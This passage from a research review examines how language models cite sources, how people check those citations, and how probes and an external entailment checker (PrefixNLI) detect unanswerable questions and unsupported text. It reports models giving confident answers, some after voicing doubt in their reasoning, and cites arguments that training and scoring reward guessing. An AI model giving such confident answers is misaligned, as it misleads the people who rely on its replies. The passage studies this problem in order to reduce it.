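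In AI-Q, the agent that writes the final report introduced 84.7% of the errors. About 70% of its errors were citation errors, in which the claim agreed with the agent's input but the chain of citations was broken. Agents that extracted text from one document at a time rarely made mistakes, while those that combined several documents made many. Hirsch and colleagues therefore replaced the intermediate agents' notes with exact snippets from the sources, which resembles the first step of Attribute First. Recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of 50 queries. The standard errors were about four points, so the gain could be partly due to chance, but it is in the direction Slobodkin and colleagues would have predicted.

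### Does faster checking catch more errors?

The 2024 evaluation can't answer this. It timed the annotators and used their verdicts as the measure of support, so there was no independent record of errors that they might have missed. Two later studies did have one:

| Aid for the reader | Average time, without and with | Accuracy, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Links made by people (Ernst and colleagues) | 108 s, 76 s | 78%, 82% |
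| Links made by Gemini (Ernst and colleagues) | 118 s, 86 s | 77%, 68% |
| Highlights made by models, wrong answers only (*HoT* (2025)) | 62 s, 47 s | 72%, 55% |

(The times in the last row cover correct and wrong answers together.)

The links from Gemini saved almost as much time as the human ones, but accuracy fell by nine points. The test had only two participants and 14 documents, so it is weak evidence by itself. The participants found Gemini's links less focused, often spanning several paragraphs.

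The experiment in *HoT* was larger, with 63 students, but its highlights linked an answer to facts in the question, not to source documents. Highlights made the students faster and better at recognising correct answers (84% against 79%), but worse at spotting wrong ones, apparently because they made every answer look more credible. At these rates, a student checking answers for an hour would catch about as many errors with highlights as without, because the extra speed offsets the lower detection rate, but would also approve far more wrong answers.

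The type of aid seems to affect how well people check a model's claims. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that a model had supposedly extracted from articles. About 30% of the facts were deliberately wrong. People worked faster with three paragraphs picked by a keyword search than with the full article, and were about as accurate. Explanations from a language model also saved time, but people who read them missed more errors. The model had been prompted to justify the answer, which probably made its explanations more misleading than neutral ones would be. Attribute First shows the reader text from the source, which is reassuring, but the same model chooses the text and writes the sentence, so the highlight may leave out a nearby passage that contradicts the sentence.

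All of these participants had been told to check. In a study of people using chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that ChatGPT's users were the most diligent, but they hovered over only about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Most were satisfied with the answers anyway. Halving the time it takes to check a citation will help readers like these catch few extra errors unless it also leads more of them to check.

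## Detecting a missing answer or an unsupported claim during generation

Citations help only the readers who check them. In two papers, Slobodkin and co-authors tried to catch problems earlier, while the model is still writing. The 2023 unanswerability study looked inside models for signs that a question has no answer in the supplied text. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025), on which Slobodkin is third author, used a second model to check each candidate word against the source.

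### Four tests for a missing answer

The 2023 study used Flan-T5, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML, which have 11, 20 and 30 billion parameters. These models are long out of date, so the methods matter more now than the scores. Slobodkin and colleagues gave each model a passage and a question from one of three datasets. SQuAD 2.0 has questions that people wrote about a single paragraph, which doesn't always contain the answer. Natural Questions (NQ) consists of Google searches, and the group made some unanswerable by pairing them with a similar paragraph from the same article that lacked the answer. MuSiQue questions need facts from several paragraphs, and in the unanswerable ones at least one fact is missing.

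The main score was F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's abstentions that were right, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose a model abstains on 30 of 100 unanswerable questions and on 10 answerable ones. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 30% and its F1 is about 43%.

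The first test added a hint to the prompt, telling the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. This raised Flan-T5's F1 on SQuAD from 37.3 to 91.5. In a trial on 400 SQuAD questions, Flan-T5 got 85.0% exactly right with that wording, but only 60.5% when told to reply "IDK" if it didn't know. The hint also made the models too cautious on answerable questions, where a different F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell by 8.3% on average across models and datasets. OPT-IML lost the most, dropping from 78.9 to 63.0 on NQ.

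Without the hint, the prompt told the models only to answer the question, so some of what Slobodkin and colleagues call overconfidence may have been the models following instructions.

The second test examined candidate answers that the models generated but did not return. Beam search, a common decoding procedure, keeps several of the most probable partial outputs at each step and returns the best one at the end. For "Who designed it?", the top candidate might be a name, with "unanswerable" in third place. The group changed the answer to "unanswerable" whenever any of the final candidates was an abstention. With three candidates, this raised Flan-UL2's F1 on SQuAD from 50.1 to 65.4. A wider search produces more replies of every kind, including a few accidental abstentions, but these would also appear for answerable questions, where the rule lowered word overlap by at most 8.7 points.

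The third test used linear probes. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it recomputes at every layer. Let *h* be the list at the last layer for the first token of the answer. The probe then estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable as

σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Slobodkin and colleagues trained each probe on only 800 examples, half of them unanswerable. With the plain prompt, the probes scored between 75.5 and 90.4. Probes on the input layer, where the numbers do not yet reflect the passage, scored between 15.1 and 48.4.

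| F1 for unanswerable questions, Flan-T5 | SQuAD | NQ | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own replies, plain prompt | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Model's own replies, with hint | 91.5 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
| Probe on last layer, plain prompt | 89.9 | 86.1 | 77.5 |
| Probe on input layer, plain prompt | 40.1 | 23.0 | 47.4 |
| Abstaining on every question | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

(The last row follows from the sizes of the test sets.)

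The gap between the first and third rows is the study's most striking result. On NQ, Flan-T5 almost never abstained, yet a simple classifier could detect from its activations that many of the questions had no answer. The NQ scores are less impressive than they look because 69% of the test questions were unanswerable, so a rule that always abstains would score only about four points lower. The evidence from SQuAD is much stronger. The hint worked about as well as the probe, so for Flan-T5 there was little practical reason to examine the activations. OPT-IML on MuSiQue was an exception, where the hint scored 54.1 and the probe 75.5.

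In the fourth test, the group applied concept erasure to check whether the model uses this information. This method changes the activations as little as possible while making it impossible for any linear classifier to recover the label. They did this only for Flan-UL2 on SQuAD, at the first token of the answer. F1 for unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The share of answerable questions that the model got exactly right also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the edit damaged more than the model's ability to abstain.

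### Does the model know?

The interpretation that a model "knows" it has no answer combines three different claims about these results, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The probes provide good evidence that the information is decodable, at least for SQuAD. Some SQuAD questions without an answer share nearly all their words with the passage, so a probe could not detect them from low word overlap alone. For example, one passage describes how Catholicism replaced the Norse religion, but the question reverses the direction by asking "What was replaced with the Norse religion?"

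Only the erasure test directly addresses the causal claim that the model uses the information. The result is consistent with that claim, but it comes from one model and one dataset. The paper reports no comparison with an equally large edit in an unrelated direction, which might also have disrupted the replies. The erasure disrupted replies to answerable questions less, which is some reason to think the effect was specific.

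The claim about knowledge goes further. The models could often tell answerable from unanswerable questions when the prompt gave them a way to say so, and the beam test shows that an abstention was often among the likely replies. These results could reflect knowledge in an everyday sense, or only a loose collection of cues that happen to work on these datasets. Slobodkin and colleagues mostly use the more careful word "encode".

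In a transfer test, they trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the others. Scores dropped but stayed well above those of the input-layer probes, which they took as evidence of an abstract signal that goes beyond shallow features of one dataset. The drop suggests that part of what each probe learned was specific to its dataset. All three datasets involve reading a passage and answering a question about it, so success across them does not show that the signal would work for, say, a maths problem with a missing number.

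The group notes that linear methods can miss information stored in more complicated forms, so the probe scores are a lower bound. It also calls for tests on other models, especially to see how the signal changes with model size.

### Is there one signal for truth?

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested transfer more broadly. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten datasets that ranged from trivia to film reviews. Most probes did better than chance on other datasets, but the probabilities of the output tokens, which require no probe, usually predicted errors just as well. The probes beat those probabilities mainly when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts.

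Orgad and colleagues say this challenges the idea of a universal truthfulness signal, and they cite the 2023 study as a source of that idea. The criticism only partly applies, because Slobodkin and colleagues looked for a signal that a passage lacks an answer, which is narrower than a signal of truth. Their signal transferred between three reading tasks, which fits the finding that signals carry over between similar skills. The newer results do count against using such a probe as a general lie detector.

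Orgad and colleagues also object to probing before the model has answered, because the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. For Mistral-7B on trivia questions, a probe at the end of the question scored 0.76 and one on the key word of the answer scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The objection matters less for unanswerable questions, because whether the passage contains an answer is fixed before the model responds.

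Their last experiment supports the 2023 study's finding of a gap. They had a model answer each question 30 times and used a probe to select one of the answers. Where the model gave many different answers or mostly wrong ones, this sometimes raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points.

### Newer models still answer too often

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that the problem persisted in later models. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, on 20 datasets, including the MuSiQue set from the 2023 study. Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning before giving a confident final answer. Like the hint in the 2023 study,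 a system prompt that described when to abstain helped, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it addresses the underlying weakness.

(A small language model decided which replies counted as abstentions, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Some of the smaller differences may be noise.)

Reasoning models may fail to abstain even with an explicit hint that a problem could be unsolvable. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five models maths problems with missing or contradictory information and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models did so in only 17% to 54% of cases. The weakest, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, invented an answer in 28% of cases. In another 55%, it kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens, sometimes after identifying that information was missing.

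Liu and colleagues then trained probes on the model's activations during reasoning, citing the 2023 study as one of the precedents. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes were right over 80% of the time. When a probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, the system inserted a strict instruction to stop guessing and pushed the model to finish. The Llama model's abstention rate rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only one point. Asking the model for its answer at intervals, and intervening if it said "I don't know", raised the abstention rate to 53.1%. The gap between the methods was much larger for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reached 73.9% with the probes and 41.6% with the questions, so using the activations helped more here than it had for Flan-T5.

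The title's "err knowingly" is still too strong. By the time the probe works well, the model has often already written something like "maybe the problem lacks sufficient information", and the probe may partly be detecting that sentence in the activations.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates probably do not describe the best current systems, but there is reason to expect the tendency to persist. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, and an abstention scores none. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and abstaining would be better. They want the scoring of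 existing benchmarks changed, because adding a few hallucination tests would not outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, adds that some errors start in pretraining, even when the training data contains no mistakes. A model can learn grammar from repeated examples, but it cannot reliably learn a detail that appears once. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* cites a chatbot that gave three different wrong titles for Kalai's dissertation. This part of the theory concerns facts recalled from memory, whereas the 2023 study gave models the text. The point about scoring applies to both, and it would explain why a model that encodes that an answer is missing might still give one.

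There is some direct evidence for this. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of the Tülu 3 model saved at successive stages of training and found that abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. But on questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, which are the closest to those in the 2023 study, abstention had already dropped sharply in an earlier stage, when the model was learning from example replies. The researchers suspect that those examples included too few such questions. Rewards for guessing are therefore probably only part of the explanation.

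### A checker outside the model

PrefixNLI uses a separate model to read the source and the text so far and judge whether the source still supports that text, so it does not depend on what the writing model encodes. Ordinary NLI models judge complete sentences, so Harary and colleagues had to define entailment for unfinished ones. A source entails a prefix if it entails some sensible completion of that prefix. In the bridge example, Source A entails "The bridge opened in", because "1932" could follow. It does not entail "The bridge opened in 1931", because no ending can correct the date.

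To train the checker, the group took summaries with errors and had GPT-4 mark the first unsupported phrase in each. They labeled every prefix that stopped before the phrase as supported and every prefix that included the whole phrase as unsupported. They also added summaries in which GPT-4 had deliberately inserted subtle errors. The resulting model, MiniTruePrefixes, has about one billion parameters.

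During writing, the checker estimates the probability *p* that the source entails the text so far plus each likely next token. If *p* is below 0.5, the system changes the token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes its probability:

new logit = old logit + λ · log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

For *p* = 0.2 and λ = 1, the added term is log(0.25), or about −1.39, which cuts the token's weight to a quarter. Suppose the writing model gives "1931" a probability of 60% and "1932" a probability of 40%, and the checker gives "1931" a *p* of 0.2 and "1932" a *p* above 0.5. The weights become 0.15 and 0.40, so the probability of "1932" rises to about 73%. With λ = 5, the value used in the experiments, the probability of "1931" would fall to about 0.15%. Tokens with *p* above 0.5 keep their scores because boosting well-supported tokens made the summaries worse.

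PrefixNLI does not need drafts of the remaining text, unlike the controlled decoding for highlights. Using drafts can penalise a good word for a mistake that comes later. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a method that used drafts took about 26 times as long as PrefixNLI and produced less faithful summaries.

The main measure of faithfulness was the share of summary sentences that another NLI model, MiniCheck, judged to be supported. The summaries covered two sets of news articles, XSum and CNN/DM:

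| Llama model | XSum | CNN/DM | Seconds per XSum summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, plain | 76.2 | 80.1 | 3.1 |
| 3B, with checker | 82.4 | 85.8 | 5.4 |
| 8B, plain | 81.5 | 87.9 | 5.3 |
| 8B, with checker | 87.0 | 90.8 | 7.2 |

The checker helped at every model size, including with models from another family, OLMo. According to the paper's abstract, the guided 3B model matches the faithfulness of the plain 8B model with half the memory. But the guided 3B model scored higher only on XSum, by 0.9 points, which is within the range of chance. On CNN/DM it scored 2.1 points lower, and when GPT-4.1 rated the summaries instead, the 8B model was slightly ahead on both datasets.

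The checker is more widely usable than a probe because the same checker works with different writing models, but it slows down every token. It also cannot produce an abstention by itself. If a model starts to answer "Who designed it?" with an invented name, the penalty may just move it to another name, unless "unanswerable" is among the candidates. Neither method can be used through an ordinary chat service, because a probe needs the model's activations and the checker needs its logits.

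The checker also makes many mistakes. On one of its two test sets, which came from real model errors, its F1 for unsupported prefixes was 47.6. This was better than the best alternative's 33.3, but it still implies many misses or false alarms. Harary and colleagues examined 30 unsupported prefixes that the checker had passed and attributed ten of these errors to misleading similarity with the source.

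They warn that such misses can make false text look trustworthy, since readers may assume that a guided summary is closer to its source than it is. An example that the paper presents as an improvement seems to illustrate this. The source article reports that the footballer Pidgeley "had been playing" for Leatherhead and could soon make his debut for Forest Green. The plain model wrote that he currently plays for Forest Green, which the paper counts as a hallucination. The guided summary calls him a "Leatherhead player".
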